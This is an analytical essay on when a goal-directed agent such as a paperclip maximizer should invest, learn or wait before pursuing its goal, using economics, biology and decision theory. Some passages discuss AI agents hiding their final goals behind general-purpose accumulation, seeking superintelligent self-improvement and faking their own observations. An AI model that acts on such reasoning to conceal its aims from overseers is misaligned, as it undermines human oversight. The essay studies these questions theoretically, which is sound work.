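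The patient planner in Camacho and colleagues' model never stops consuming, although they describe it as putting investment before consumption. With a discount rate of 6% and an initial capital stock at 1% of the ceiling, their formulas imply that the planner consumes about 16% of output from the first day. Consumption then grows by 8% a year until capital reaches the ceiling after 75 years. The planner consumes throughout because the model assumes diminishing returns. The results therefore support the claim that a patient agent should accumulate a great deal, but not that it should put off its final goal. Consuming nothing while accumulating suits only an agent that, like the paperclip maximizer, doesn't care when its rewards arrive.

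### What annual plants do

A plant that lives for one season faces much the same problem as the factory. Its leaves and roots capture energy that can build more leaves and roots, but only its seeds reach the next year. Cohen pioneered the mathematical treatment of this choice between growth and seeds in 1971. In the simplest models, where the season has a fixed length, the plant that leaves the most seeds puts all its energy into growth until a certain date and then switches entirely to reproduction. In Macevicz and Oster's classical model of insect colonies, the best strategy is likewise to raise only workers at first and then only males and future queens.

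Real seasons end unpredictably. King and Roughgarden studied this case in *Graded allocation between vegetative and reproductive growth for annual plants* (1982) and found that the best plan can be graded, with leaves and seeds growing side by side for part of the season. This result depends on what the plant maximizes, so an uncertain horizon does not always make the switch gradual. They used the geometric mean of seed yield across years, which falls to zero if a single year yields nothing, because a lineage that sets no seed in one year may die out however well it did in other years.

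Koshkin, Zalles and colleagues (2022), in *Optimal allocation in annual plants with density dependent fitness*, cover cases between the geometric mean and the ordinary average. In their model, the season has a safe period followed by a volatile one, during which death is equally likely at any moment. They prove that a plant maximizing its expected yield makes at most one abrupt switch from growth to seed production, even with a random lifetime. A phase that mixes the two becomes possible only when each extra seed counts for less than the one before. The paperclip maximizer is like the first kind of plant because it wants the highest expected count, a preference of the sort Koshkin and colleagues call "gambler's utilities". This agrees with the hazard calculation above, where the agent made one abrupt switch in year 86 and accepted a 73 in 74 chance of failure.

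How the agent values its total number of clips affects the best plan only when the deadline is random. With a known deadline, the plan that makes the most clips is best even if the agent values the total by its logarithm or square root. With a random deadline, an agent that strongly wants to avoid ending with nothing should make some clips early, as the cautious plant sets some seed early.

Spreading risk can justify a longer delay. In the model of Koshkin and colleagues, reproduction starts earlier the more closely the lifetimes of related plants are correlated. A single frost could kill every plant of a late-flowering type before any reproduce, but if the plants die independently, some will live long enough to flower. A cautious paperclip agent could likewise divide itself among many sites with unrelated dangers. Each site could then wait longer before producing.

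The biological evidence for an abrupt switch from growth to reproduction is weaker than the simple models suggest. Several insect species raise workers and reproductives at the same time, which researchers have usually explained as a hedge against variable seasons. *Adaptive dynamic resource allocation in annual eusocial insects* (2007) disputes that explanation and argues that environmental variation need not produce gradual investment. *Annual Plant Life Histories and the Paradigm of Resource Allocation* (1992) points out that an abrupt switch also depends on the assumption that growth and reproduction are separate functions competing for the same resources. The factory model makes the same assumption, which fails for an agent that has to sell clips to buy machines, because its production also funds its growth.

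Even during the growth phase, a plant can divide its resources in different ways. *Optimal allocation of two resources in annual plants* (McMorris and Ledder, 2025) models a plant that must divide both carbohydrates and mineral nutrients among shoots, roots and fruits. Economists have a theorem about the same problem for an agent with several kinds of capital.

### Different destinations, same road

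The turnpike theorem, published by Dorfman, Samuelson and Solow in 1958, concerns an economy with many goods, each of which can help to produce others. A planner starts with given stocks and a fixed number of years, and wants to finish with as much as possible of some chosen mixture, say two tonnes of steel for every tonne of wheat. One set of proportions, called the von Neumann equilibrium after the mathematician John von Neumann, lets all the stocks grow together at the fastest possible rate. According to the theorem, if the horizon is long enough, the best plan stays close to those proportions for all but a small fraction of the time, whatever mixture the planner wants at the end.

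A driver on a long journey goes out of the way to join a turnpike, a fast toll road, stays on it for most of the distance, and leaves near the destination. Two drivers bound for different towns may therefore share nearly the whole route. The mathematician Zaslavski traces the name "turnpike" to work by Samuelson in 1948. His general statement of the turnpike property is roughly that good plans hardly depend on the length of the period or the conditions at either end, except near the ends.

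The turnpike theorem is probably the best formal support for the idea that agents with different final goals should behave alike for a long time. It also supplies the premise about specialized equipment that the claim about visible behaviour needed. In Calogero's two-sector example, general-purpose machines can build either more machines like themselves or specialized plants, and only the plants make the final product, clips. With s years left, a new clip plant will run for s years. A new general-purpose machine that builds α clip plants a year will yield αs²/2 plant-years by the end, so it is the better investment as long as more than 2/α years remain.

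At α = 10%, then, an agent that wants clips and has a century should build only general-purpose machines for 80 years and only clip plants for the last 20. An agent that wanted diamonds would do the same for the first 80 years and then build diamond plants. If they had a thousand years, the two agents would act identically for the first 980. An observer could not tell them apart during that time unless they started with a few specialized plants. Each agent would run those plants throughout, because they can do nothing else, and so reveal its goal.

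The theorem's conditions limit how far it applies to agents in general. It assumes that the planners have the same technology and starting stocks, and that they want things the economy can make. An agent that wants to bend wire by hand for as many hours as possible has no reason to follow the turnpike. A turnpike can also include consumption as well as accumulation. In the one-good growth model that HET Website's *Optimal Growth* describes, a longer horizon brings the best path closer to the path with no final date, which leads to a steady level of capital at which a society still consumes every year. Two agents could therefore follow the same turnpike for centuries while each was already getting what it ultimately wanted.

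### Growth among rivals

Now suppose the agent has a rival with equal capital, and both can grow at 10% a year. If the agent diverts a tenth of its investment to making paperclips while its rival reinvests everything, the agent grows at 9%. After 100 years it has e⁻¹, or 37%, of its rival's capital, and after 1,000 years it has less than 0.005%. If it had diverted only a hundredth, it would have 90% after 100 years.

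A paperclip maximizer cares about its own clips and not about its rank, so being smaller than another agent matters to it only if the larger agent can take what the smaller one has or claim the resources that both need next. In that case, the smaller agent loses its later share of the market, the planet or the galaxy by making clips early, as well as the capital it could have built.

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson applies this reasoning to an extreme case, a wave of colonists spreading between stars. Each colony grows at its star for a while, then launches ships to other stars. He assumes that the colonists have varied values, that colonies act independently, and that nobody enforces property rights in unclaimed stars, so the first ship to land gets the star. Colonists who pause for pleasure fall behind. After enough generations, the colonists at the leading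 edge are those who travel at the highest average speed they can sustain, whatever the first colonists wanted.

Colonies at that frontier keep growing without producing anything else. Each may launch an enormous number of ships, but on average only one survives to found a new colony. Hanson finds that colonists have "infinite patience" for investments whose returns keep up with the wave. In two of the cases he analyses, a colony should launch no ships until its growth at home slows down. This is the same switching rule, applied to departure instead of production. Colonists who end up behind the frontier hurry to catch up, and the wave leaves exhausted or abandoned stars behind it.

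This competition need not eliminate final goals and leave only the pursuit of resources, because an agent can postpone a goal without giving it up, and storing a goal takes very little. A ship that can build an industry at another star needs a vast library of engineering and astronomy. An instruction to make paperclips once there is nothing left to claim would add almost nothing to that library. If the instruction slowed the ship by one part in a trillion, then over ten billion light-years the ship would fall a hundredth of a light-year behind a rival without it, or less than four days' travel at close to the speed of light. In endless space, even that lag would eventually be decisive. But the expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies out of reach, so the race ends before the lag becomes significant.

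On this view, competition puts agents at a disadvantage only if they produce early. The agent that diverted a tenth of its investment to production fell to 37% of its rival's size, while one that diverted nothing until the last star was claimed would have kept level. Both arguments predict that a patient paperclip maximizer at the frontier would behave just like a colonist who wants only to expand. They differ about what happens afterwards. As unclaimed stars run out, the return on further expansion falls, as it does under a ceiling, and an agent with another goal has no reason to use up its remaining resources on expansion.

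The patient strategy also has demanding conditions. The agent must copy its goal faithfully over billions of years, which error-correcting codes make much easier for software than for animals. It must also be able to hold what it has claimed, or it would have to keep spending resources on defence. And selection needs many generations to have much effect. *Space races* contrasts Hanson's model, in which settlers make many short hops, with settlement by long-range probes, which takes few generations and may give competition much less influence over what the settlers become.

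Rivals can also make it dangerous to switch from investing to producing. In the century-long factory, suppose one agent stops investing in year 90, the efficient date, and its rival carries on. By year 95, the first has 61% of the second's capital and may be unable to defend its machines. If both fear this, both may keep building past year 90. Each would make 18% fewer clips by waiting until year 95, and none by waiting until year 100. Both would do better if they agreed to stop together and each could check that the other had stopped. Hanson (2008), in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, similarly expects the behaviour of humanity's descendants in space to depend on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era.

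## When gathering knowledge should come first

The owner of the paperclip factory knew its growth rate, its hazard rate and the output of every machine before starting. A real agent would have to find most of this out, using time and materials that could otherwise go into machines or paperclips. Bostrom's argument gives the agent a reason to learn, but how much it should learn, and whether it should do so first, depend on how useful the answers would be and how much time and material it would take to find them.

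### Good's theorem

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that an agent that maximizes expected utility never expects to lose by looking at free information before it decides. "Free" means that looking does not itself lower the agent's utility and that the agent can ignore what it finds. Skyrms notes in *The Value of Knowledge* that Leonard Savage proved a form of the theorem in 1954, and that the philosopher Frank Ramsey sketched a version in two manuscript pages in the 1920s.

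The proof takes a few lines. Suppose a test has several possible results. Let P(k) be the probability of result k, and let V(a, k) be the utility the agent expects from act a if the result is k. An agent that skips the test has to choose one act for all the results, so the most it can expect is

maxₐ Σₖ P(k)·V(a, k).

An agent that tests first can choose a different act for each result, and it expects

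Σₖ P(k)·maxₐ V(a, k).

Whatever the test's result, the agent can still choose the act it would have chosen without the test. The best act given the result is therefore at least as good as that one, and since this is true for each result, it is true on average. The agent expects to do strictly better if at least one possible result would make it prefer a different act.

Graves's *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* extends the theorem to evidence that shifts the agent's probabilities without giving it certainty, such as a glimpse in poor light.

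Skyrms points out that the proof assumes the test doesn't spoil what it tests. In an Abbott and Costello film, Costello has to keep a match dry until a crucial moment, and he makes sure it is dry by lighting it beforehand, which uses it up. The proof also requires the agent to expect that its later self will learn correctly and act on what it has learned. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (2026) restates the theorem as saying that such an agent "trusts a more informed version of itself". A paperclip maximizer can't count on this if its studies might change its final goal.

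### What a test is worth

Suppose an agent has a stock of wire and two designs of paperclip machine. One design makes two clips from each unit of wire and the other makes one, but the agent has no idea which is better. If it picks one at random, it will make 1.5 clips per unit on average. If it first runs a test that identifies the better design but uses up a share c of the wire, it will make 2(1 − c) clips per original unit, which is more than 1.5 as long as c is below 25%.

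Many tests cost about the same however much wire is waiting. If this one uses 100 units, its appeal depends on the size of the stock:

| Wire in stock | Clips expected without the test | Clips after the test |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 300 | 200 |
| 400 | 600 | 600 |
| 1,000 | 1,500 | 1,800 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,500,000 | 1,999,800 |

If the agent has more than 400 units of wire, it should test. With less, it should either guess or get more wire and test later, if it has the time. Wealth can come before knowledge because a richer agent has more to gain from the same answer.

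The agent also doesn't need the result of a design test until it makes its first clip. In the century-long factory with 10% growth, 100 units of capital would grow to about 810,000 by year 90, when production starts. An agent that spends those 100 units on the test in the first year gives up 810,000 units for a result it could have bought for 100 in year 90. It should delay the test until there is just enough time to finish it before production starts.

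Knowledge about how to grow is more useful the earlier the agent gains it. If a discovery raises the growth rate from 10% to 11%, the agent ends with about 2.5 times as many clips if it makes the discovery at the start, 1.6 times as many if in year 45, and hardly any more if in year 90. So the agent should first study machines, energy and its own safety, and leave paperclip design until late. This supports the claim that an observer would have trouble guessing an agent's final goal from its early behaviour, since its research, like its equipment, would be useful for many goals.

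General knowledge also has the advantage that one answer can improve several decisions. A finding about metal fatigue might help the agent build better machines, roofs and paperclips. *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable* (2026) studies this effect for decision problems of any kind.

Information that could not change any decision is worth nothing to a paperclip maximizer. Suppose the better of two designs makes two clips per unit of wire, the other makes one, and the agent is 90% sure that design A is better. It expects 1.9 clips per unit from A, so it should give up at most 5% of its wire for a perfect test. It should give up no wire for a single test that is right three times out of four, because even if the result favoured B, the agent would still be 75% sure of A and would choose it anyway. A series of three such tests can be worth running, because the agent would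 switch to B if all three favoured it. As an agent becomes more certain, further study is usually worth less to it, and eventually the study uses more resources than it can gain.

Study also takes time. If the two-design agent has one machine, a fixed deadline and all the wire it can use, learning the better design lets it make more paperclips only if the learning takes less than a quarter of the time available. That limit is two and a half years if the deadline is ten years away, and 90 minutes if it is six hours away.

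If an agent has no deadline but faces a constant hazard rate r, the longest study worth undertaking lasts ln(4/3)/r years, which is almost six years at a hazard of 5% a year and about seven months at 50%. Bigger discoveries justify longer studies. A study that would multiply output by m is worth up to 1 − 1/m of a fixed horizon, or 99% for a hundredfold improvement. So learning fills most of an agent's time only if the discovery is large, slow to make and impossible to make while producing.

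### Learning by making paperclips

In the two-design example, the least wasteful test is to make some paperclips. The agent can put one unit of wire through either design and count the clips. If it gets two, it keeps that design, and if it gets one, it switches. On average, it makes half a clip fewer than if it had known the better design from the start. It learns which design is better before making its third clip, without delaying production.

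Researchers call problems of this kind multi-armed bandits, after "one-armed bandit", a nickname for the slot machine. The agent chooses repeatedly among options whose average payoffs it doesn't know, and each choice brings both a payoff and some information. Exploring means trying an option to learn about it, while exploiting means using the option that looks best so far.

Suppose a proven machine makes 1,500 paperclips a day. A new machine makes either 2,000 or 500, with equal probability, and the agent can find out which by using it for a day instead. The new machine's expected output is 1,250, so the agent loses 250 clips on average during the trial. If the new machine is better, the agent gains 500 clips on every later day, so the average gain is 250 clips a day. With two days left, counting the day of the trial, the expected loss and gain are equal. With more than two days left, the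 agent should try the new machine immediately, and on the last day it should never try it. The agent should explore early in this example, but it still makes paperclips while it explores.

Results are usually noisier than this, so an agent needs many trials to find the better option. A company choosing between two website layouts might try both for a while, then use the more profitable one for the rest of the month. Garivier, Kaufmann and Lattimore (2016) prove in *On Explore-Then-Commit Strategies* that such a plan is worse than staying free to switch between layouts throughout. They measure each strategy by its regret, which is how much less it is expected to earn than using the better option every time.

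In their model, each payoff varies around its option's average with a standard deviation of one, and Δ is the gap between the two averages. When the number of choices T is very large, the regret of the best strategy of each type is approximately as follows:

| Strategy | Δ known | Δ unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Try each option a fixed number of times, then commit | 4 ln(T)/Δ | no workable version |
| Try both until the evidence is strong enough, then commit | ln(T)/Δ | 4 ln(T)/Δ |
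| Choose freely throughout | ln(T)/(2Δ) | 2 ln(T)/Δ |

An option can take an early lead by luck, so an agent that can't switch after committing has to test for longer first. If the agent can still switch when later results are disappointing, it can start favouring the apparent winner sooner.

Committing after a well-designed test therefore doubles the regret, but the extra loss is tiny. With a known gap of one clip and a million units of wire, the three formulas give losses of about 55, 14 and 7 clips, out of a possible two million. Choosing blindly and never learning would lose half a million on average. Nearly all the benefit comes from learning at all, so an agent with some small reason to prefer separate phases could reasonably accept the extra loss. Regret also grows so slowly that a thousand times as much wire would make it only one and a half times as large. A good strategy therefore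 uses the worse design for a share of the time that shrinks towards zero as the horizon lengthens.

Separate phases of study and production can even match the best possible long-run rate if there are enough of them. In *Double Explore-then-Commit* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2020), the agent tests both options briefly and then uses the apparent winner for a long time. Production alone gives it an accurate estimate of that option. It then tests the rejected option again until it can tell whether the first test was misleading, and makes its final choice. The method suits clinical trials and other work in which results arrive slowly, because the agent needs to review them only a few times. An agent's return to testing therefore doesn't show that it has lost interest in its goal.

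In these models, a bad trial reduces output only a little. If a new machine might explode and destroy the factory, the agent has a much stronger reason to finish testing a small, distant copy before production begins. The agent also has to study first when production teaches it nothing about the question. For example, making paperclips on a working machine would not show it how to build a fusion reactor, however many it made.

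### Reasons to remain ignorant

Bostrom lists several cases in which an agent has little reason to seek information or intelligence. An agent with reliable expert advisers may not need to know much itself. Knowledge also takes time and effort to acquire, and storage and processing to keep. An agent may also have little reason to correct inconsistent probabilities. It might accept a set of bets that is bound to lose money, but if it never bets, or expects to meet no clever bookmakers, it may lose little by leaving its beliefs as they are. Bostrom gives the sea squirt as an example of an animal that stops needing its intelligence. Its larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself for life and digests part of its own brain.

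Bostrom makes one large exception, for an agent with fairly unbounded goals that is in a position to become the first superintelligence and so shape the future as it likes. Such an agent would place a very high value on improving its own mind. This applies to a paperclip maximizer with that opportunity, but not to one that runs a workshop in a world full of equally capable agents.

Some agents should refuse information even when it is free. The usual view is that apparent exceptions to Good's theorem always involve some hidden downside to learning. Wheeler's *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too* describes this view as "lore". It seems right for one of the cases in Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, where someone about to read a crime novel has good reason not to look up the villain first, because knowing would spoil the suspense they would enjoy.

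In another of Schwarz's cases, which is harder to explain away, a reliable predictor has already put money into one of two boxes. If she predicted that the agent would look out of the window to check for rain, she put $1 in the black box. Otherwise, she put $2 in the white box. The agent thinks the two predictions equally likely. If it doesn't look, it will take the white box and can expect $1. If it looks, it will conclude that she predicted this and take the black box, which by its current estimate has only an even chance of containing $1. Under causal decision theory, which judges an act by what it would bring about, the agent should therefore not look, even though looking is free.

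Predictors of this kind are rare, but agents often try to anticipate each other. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) notes that the theorem's guarantee can fail in strategic settings, because an agent's acts may change how likely different states of the world are. Suppose a rival can threaten to burn down the factory unless the agent hands over half its wire. If the rival knows that the agent never reads its letters, the rival has no reason to send the threat. Bostrom's caveats also cover this case, since he says that the standard model of information assumes agents can't see one another's inner workings.

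### An agent that wants knowledge for its own sake

Knowledge is an instrumental goal for a paperclip maximizer, but the computer scientist Laurent Orseau designed a theoretical agent for which it is the final goal. The agent, described in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, aims to explore its world completely, with no rewards to maximize and no teacher.

Ring and Orseau define a knowledge-seeking agent in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*. The agent begins with all the computer programs that could be producing its observations, each with a prior probability. Every observation rules out the programs that would have produced something else. The agent's utility is −ρ(h), where h is its history so far and ρ(h) is the total prior probability of the programs still consistent with that history, so it gains by ruling programs out. It counts only how much it will know a fixed number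 of steps ahead, so it would go through its own investment phase, accepting that it learns little now in order to know more later.

A knowledge-seeking agent doesn't have to choose between exploring and exploiting. For it, "exploration is exploitation", as Orseau told MIRI, an AI safety institute, in the interview *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013). But such an agent needs a careful definition of knowledge. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) explains that an agent seeking unpredictable observations gets distracted by noise, so it might watch static on a screen forever. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) describes an improved version that doesn't count noise as information and avoids traps it couldn't escape.

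The knowledge seeker and the paperclip maximizer could behave alike for years, since both would run experiments and try to survive. Ring and Orseau also argue that a reward-seeking agent and a goal-seeking agent would both fake their own observations if they could. The knowledge seeker would not keep doing so, because it would learn nothing about the outside world from observations it had written itself. Their goal-seeking agent succeeds when it observes the right things, so the contrast doesn't extend to a maximizer that wants actual paperclips.

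The two agents' choices can differ sooner, depending on how much wire they have. A maximizer with 300 units should refuse the 100-unit design test, because it expects 450 clips by guessing and only 400 by testing. With 1,000 units, it should accept. Apart from any use it has for the wire in later experiments, the knowledge seeker values the answer equally in both cases. It would be just as interested in an equally uncertain question about the chemistry of a distant star.

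Once the maximizer has answered the questions that bear on paperclips, it stops studying and starts making them. The knowledge seeker keeps studying, and makes paperclips only if it expects to learn from it. If it ever ruled out every hypothesis that observation could rule out, all its options would be equally good. If it then broke ties alphabetically, as Ring and Orseau's agents do, its next action would depend on how its actions were labelled.

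## Whether delay can go on for ever

In the century-long factory example, the agent eventually stops building because it has a deadline. At 10% growth, the switching rule tells it to start making paperclips when ten years remain. Without a deadline, more than ten years always remain, so an agent that follows the rule builds every year and never makes a paperclip.

### A press that works once

*General Discounting versus Average Reward* (Hutter, 2006) gives a simple case in which an agent can collect a reward only once, and the reward at step k is (k − 1)/k. For example, suppose a paperclip press improves with age but breaks after one use. It would make nothing in year 1, 500,000 clips in year 2, 900,000 in year 10 and 999,000 in year 1,000. Waiting from year k to year k + 1 always adds 1,000,000/(k(k + 1)) clips, so an agent that will exist for m years should use the press in year m. An agent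 that will exist for ever can always get more by waiting another year, so it never uses the press and gets nothing, although it could have had as close to a million clips as it liked.

Each comparison the agent makes is correct, since pressing next year is better than pressing this year. But each comparison assumes that the agent will press next year, and an agent that acts on all of them never presses. The possible gain from waiting also becomes small. By year 100, pressing would make 990,000 clips, and waiting longer could add at most 10,000.

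An earlier paper, Hutter's *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, has a case in which waiting takes up very little of a long life. Here a wait of r steps entitles the agent to r² steps of reward. The best plan for a life of T steps is one wait followed by one run of reward, with r + r² = T. In a life of 110 steps, the agent waits for 10 and collects for 100. In a life of 10,100 steps it waits for 100, or about 1% of the time, and in a life of 1,001,000 steps it waits for 1,000, or about 0.1%. (The total reward is r², although the formula printed in the paper works out at r.)

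As the agent's life gets longer, the share of it spent waiting shrinks towards zero, but the first reward comes later and later. An immortal agent that follows the limit of these plans waits for ever. The share of time spent waiting therefore jumps from almost nothing to 100%, so we can't work out what an immortal agent would do by studying very long-lived ones.

The immortal agent in this case has much better options. It could wait 10 steps and collect for 100, then wait 100 and collect for 10,000, and so on, so that the share of its time spent collecting approaches 100%. It misses these options only because it copies the plans of mortal agents. The owner of the one-use press, by contrast, can always do better by choosing a later date.

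### The indefinitely postponed splurge

Economists met the same difficulty when they asked how much a society that never ends should save. Tjalling Koopmans considered a planner who gives everyone's welfare equal weight, whenever they live. Suppose the population grows by 2% a year and invested goods grow at the same rate. If a million people each give up a loaf of bread, two million people can each have an extra loaf 35 years later, or four million can 70 years later. Whenever the planner considers handing out the bread, waiting longer would let more people have it.

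Shiell (2005), in *Population, Impartiality and Sustainability in the Neoclassical Growth Model*, explains that the society therefore never reaches the period of high consumption it is saving for. Koopmans named this "the paradox of the indefinitely postponed splurge" in 1967. Shiell also considers a planner with a fixed final date. The planner can use up all the capital by then, but if the date is distant, it should build capital up first. The later the date, the less the first generation consumes, and in the limit the society saves everything.

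Two years before he named the paradox, Koopmans worked out in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning* how impatient a planner must be to avoid it. If the planner adds up welfare per head and ignores population size, a best path exists at a discount rate of zero but not at any negative rate. If the planner instead multiplies welfare per head by population, and population grows by 2% a year, the effect is the same as lowering the discount rate by 2 percentage points. The planner would then have to discount by at least 2% a year, which many people think is unfair to those born later.

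Shiell avoids discounting by ruling out every plan in which consumption per head ever falls. This excludes splurges, which use up capital and so force consumption to fall afterwards. Without splurges to save for, the best remaining plan rises steadily to the highest level of consumption that can last for ever. Shiell then builds the same idea into the planner's values by treating any consumption above that level as bad. As a result, the planner can prefer a plan that leaves everybody worse off. In Shiell's example, one society alternates between consuming a little less and a little more than the lasting level. A second society wastes some of its output, so all its members consume less than their counterparts in the first, but the planner ranks it higher because nobody in it exceeds the lasting level.

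Shiell's rule against falling consumption suits a society better than it suits the owner of the press. The owner's output is above zero in only one year and must fall afterwards, so under the rule the owner could never press.

### A horizon that moves

Koopmans's planner and the owner of the press have clear preferences that never change. They can still delay for ever because no best plan exists, just as there is no largest number below one. An agent can also delay for ever because its preferences change over time.

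*Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) describes an agent with a similar growing prize, worth 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third and so on. The agent cares only about rewards at the current step and the next one. At step 1, it decides to wait and collect 2/3 at step 2. But at step 2 it has begun to care about step 3, where the prize is 3/4, so it waits again. At every step it plans to collect at the next one, so it never collects the prize.

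The agent keeps delaying because its horizon moves forward with it at each step. An agent with a short but fixed horizon, which cared only about steps 1 and 2, would collect 2/3 at step 2.

Lattimore and Hutter prove that an agent is safe from such changes of plan if the relative importance it gives to any two future dates stays the same as time passes. Agents with a fixed final date or a constant discount rate meet this condition. Many people don't. They would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30 days, but 30 days later they would rather have $100 today than $110 tomorrow. Lattimore and Hutter also show that an agent that comes very close to meeting the condition loses very little, so small rounding errors in a discount rate do little harm.

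An agent that foresees that it will change its mind can give up some reward to prevent this. At step 1, the agent with the two-step horizon can take 1/2 immediately. If it expects to put off collecting at step 2, waiting is worth nothing to it. It should therefore be willing to accept a loss of up to 1/6 to bind itself to collecting 2/3 at step 2. Programs that play chess and similar games also have a moving horizon, because they commonly look a fixed number of moves ahead. Lattimore and Hutter think that this rarely causes serious trouble, presumably because few games keep offering a slightly better prize for waiting.

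### Trusting the next version

An agent can delay for ever even when a best plan exists, its preferences stay fixed and it gains nothing by waiting. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, imagine an agent whose goal is to get a certain button pressed, no matter when. If it does nothing, it will be in the same situation at the next step. It reasons that it will then either press the button or have found a good argument that the button will get pressed later. Either way, the button gets pressed, so the agent needn't press it now. Every later version of the agent reasons the same way, and the button stays unpressed. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox.

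The trust is circular because each version's only reason for waiting is its assumption that the next version will have a good reason for whatever it does.

In the formal version of the argument, an agent presses the button by default and does something else only if it can prove that the alternative is at least as good. Suppose the agent and its successor use the same formal system, and the agent accepts that whatever its successor proves is true. The agent can then prove that waiting is at least as good as pressing. But a system that includes the claim that whatever it proves is true can prove its own consistency, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, any such system powerful enough for ordinary arithmetic is inconsistent. An inconsistent system can prove anything, including that a terrible plan is at least as good as pressing the button.

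Without that assumption, the agent cannot prove that even an obviously harmless change to itself is safe. Researchers call this the Löbian obstacle, after a theorem by the logician Martin Löb. It seriously handicaps a machine that is supposed to improve itself. The agent does press the button, though, because that is its default when it can't vouch for its successor.

One compromise is to let each version approve only a successor that uses a slightly weaker formal system. An agent that starts seven levels up can hand over to a successor seven times and then has to stop. Fallenstein and Soares find this unsatisfactory because a self-improving agent would soon run out of levels.

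A chain with no last level has its own problem. Yudkowsky (2013), in *The Procrastination Paradox*, reports a theorem by Marcello Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong that if each theory in an endless series proves the next one sound, the theories can be true only in number systems that contain extra "numbers" larger than all the ordinary ones (0, 1, 2 and so on). In such a system, it can be true that the button gets pressed at some step even though that step is one of the extra numbers, which no clock will ever reach.

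Fallenstein and Soares are more hopeful about restricting the kinds of claim on which an agent trusts its successor. The agent could trust its successor's proof that the AI will never destroy the world, because if that claim is false, the AI will destroy the world at some definite time. The agent can then justify any number of handovers. The restriction rules out trusting a proof that the button will eventually be pressed, because no finite wait can show that claim to be false.

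Fallenstein and Soares point out that the paradox arose in almost the same form in a system that used probabilities instead of proofs, which suggests that it isn't just a quirk of formal logic. It does require that the agent know of no last step. If there is a known last step, the version at that step has no successor to rely on and must press the button itself. But if the agent doesn't foresee the end, it may be switched off while it is still relying on its successor.

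### What the remedies cost

A finite horizon gives the owner of the press a best plan, stops Lattimore and Hutter's agent from changing its mind and breaks the circle of trust. But this only works if somebody knows when the end will come. Hutter observes that an agent's lifetime is often unknown in advance, because people decide how long to run a system by how well it performs. Waiting for the last moment is also risky. An agent that expects to exist for 1,000 years can make 999,000 clips by pressing in the last year, but it makes none if the end comes a year early. It would have made 998,000 by pressing in year 500.

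An agent that discounts later rewards will use the press even without a final date. If it discounts by a fraction d for each year of waiting, it should use the press in the first year k for which k² is at least 1/d.

| Discount for each year of waiting | Year in which the agent presses | Clips made |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 800,000 |
| 1% | 10 | 900,000 |
| 0.1% | 32 | 968,750 |
| 0.0001% | 1,000 | 999,000 |

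A discount of one part in a million is enough to turn an endless wait into one of a thousand years. It also settles the informal version of the button problem, in which the agent concluded only that waiting was as good as pressing. Any preference for the earlier date, however slight, then decides the matter. (It can't rescue an agent whose formal system is inconsistent.)

Such a tiny discount is enough for the press because the press improves more and more slowly. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (Casper, 2020) describes a store of utility that doubles at every step but needs a fixed amount of upkeep. An agent with an infinite horizon keeps up the store for ever and never opens it. A discount of 10% per step would not change this, because the doubling outweighs it. The discount would have to be about 50% for the agent to stop waiting.

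A discount rate high enough to stop the waiting may also make the agent too short-sighted for its other work. According to Hutter, an agent that discounts by 5% per step plans only about 10 to 20 steps ahead, and every horizon is too short for some task. Looking five moves ahead is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess. Hutter also considers discounts that let an agent look further ahead as it ages, much as a person might plan 20 years ahead at age 20 and 50 years ahead at age 50. One natural choice is to weight a reward at step k by 1/k². But an agent that used this discount from the start would press in year 2, for only half a million clips.

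A paperclip maximizer would also have to change its goal before it could discount later clips. A yearly risk of destruction has the same effect on the calculation without changing the goal, and Lattimore and Hutter mention a constant risk of death as one justification for a constant discount rate. With a 1% risk each year, the owner of the press should press in year 10. Unlike a discount rate, however, this risk may well be something the agent can reduce, for example by building a thicker wall. In year k, it should keep waiting as long as the risk in the coming year is below 1/k². If the risk starts low enough and the agent halves it every year, the risk always stays below that threshold, so the agent again waits for ever and never makes any paperclips.

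An agent may keep waiting despite a large hazard if the prize grows quickly enough. Casper gives the example of a coin game that starts with winnings of $2. At each turn, the agent can take its winnings or flip the coin. Suppose heads triples the winnings, while tails wipes them out and costs the agent $1 on the first turn, $2 on the second and so on. Flipping always has a higher expected value than stopping, even though each flip carries a 50% chance of ruin. The chance of surviving ten flips is 1 in 1,024, and an agent that never stops will lose with probability 1. The factory with a 5% hazard was a milder gamble of the same kind, but because it had a deadline, one agent in 74 survived to make its paperclips.

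Physical limits are a better reason to expect that delay must end somewhere, because nobody has to choose them and they stop growth of the kind in Casper's store. But they may still allow an extremely long wait. Paperclips come in whole numbers, so the press stops improving once it can make 999,999 of them, in year 1,000,000. A strict maximizer would wait from year 1,000 to year 1,000,000 for the last 999 clips. It might also be unsure whether the limits are real. If it gives even a small probability to physics that allows endless growth, the enormous number of clips it could make in that case may outweigh everything else in its calculations.

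The owner of the press could instead settle on a good enough date. If it presses in year 100, it gives up at most 1% of what it could ever have had. This sacrifices less than a high discount rate would and is safer than waiting for a final year. But when year 100 arrives, a maximizer can still make 99 more clips by waiting until year 101, so it has a reason to break its commitment. Either the agent must stick to its plans, or somebody else must enforce the date. For Casper's store, no date is good enough in this sense, because opening it at any step yields about half as much as opening it one step later.

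### Two waits with an end

Benjamin Franklin left the enforcement to others. In a 1789 codicil to his will, he gave £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia, to be lent at 5% interest to young married tradesmen. The French writer Charles-Joseph Mathon de la Cour had earlier published a friendly parody in which a character leaves small sums to earn interest for up to 500 years. Franklin took up the idea but chose 200 years, with a large payment after 100.

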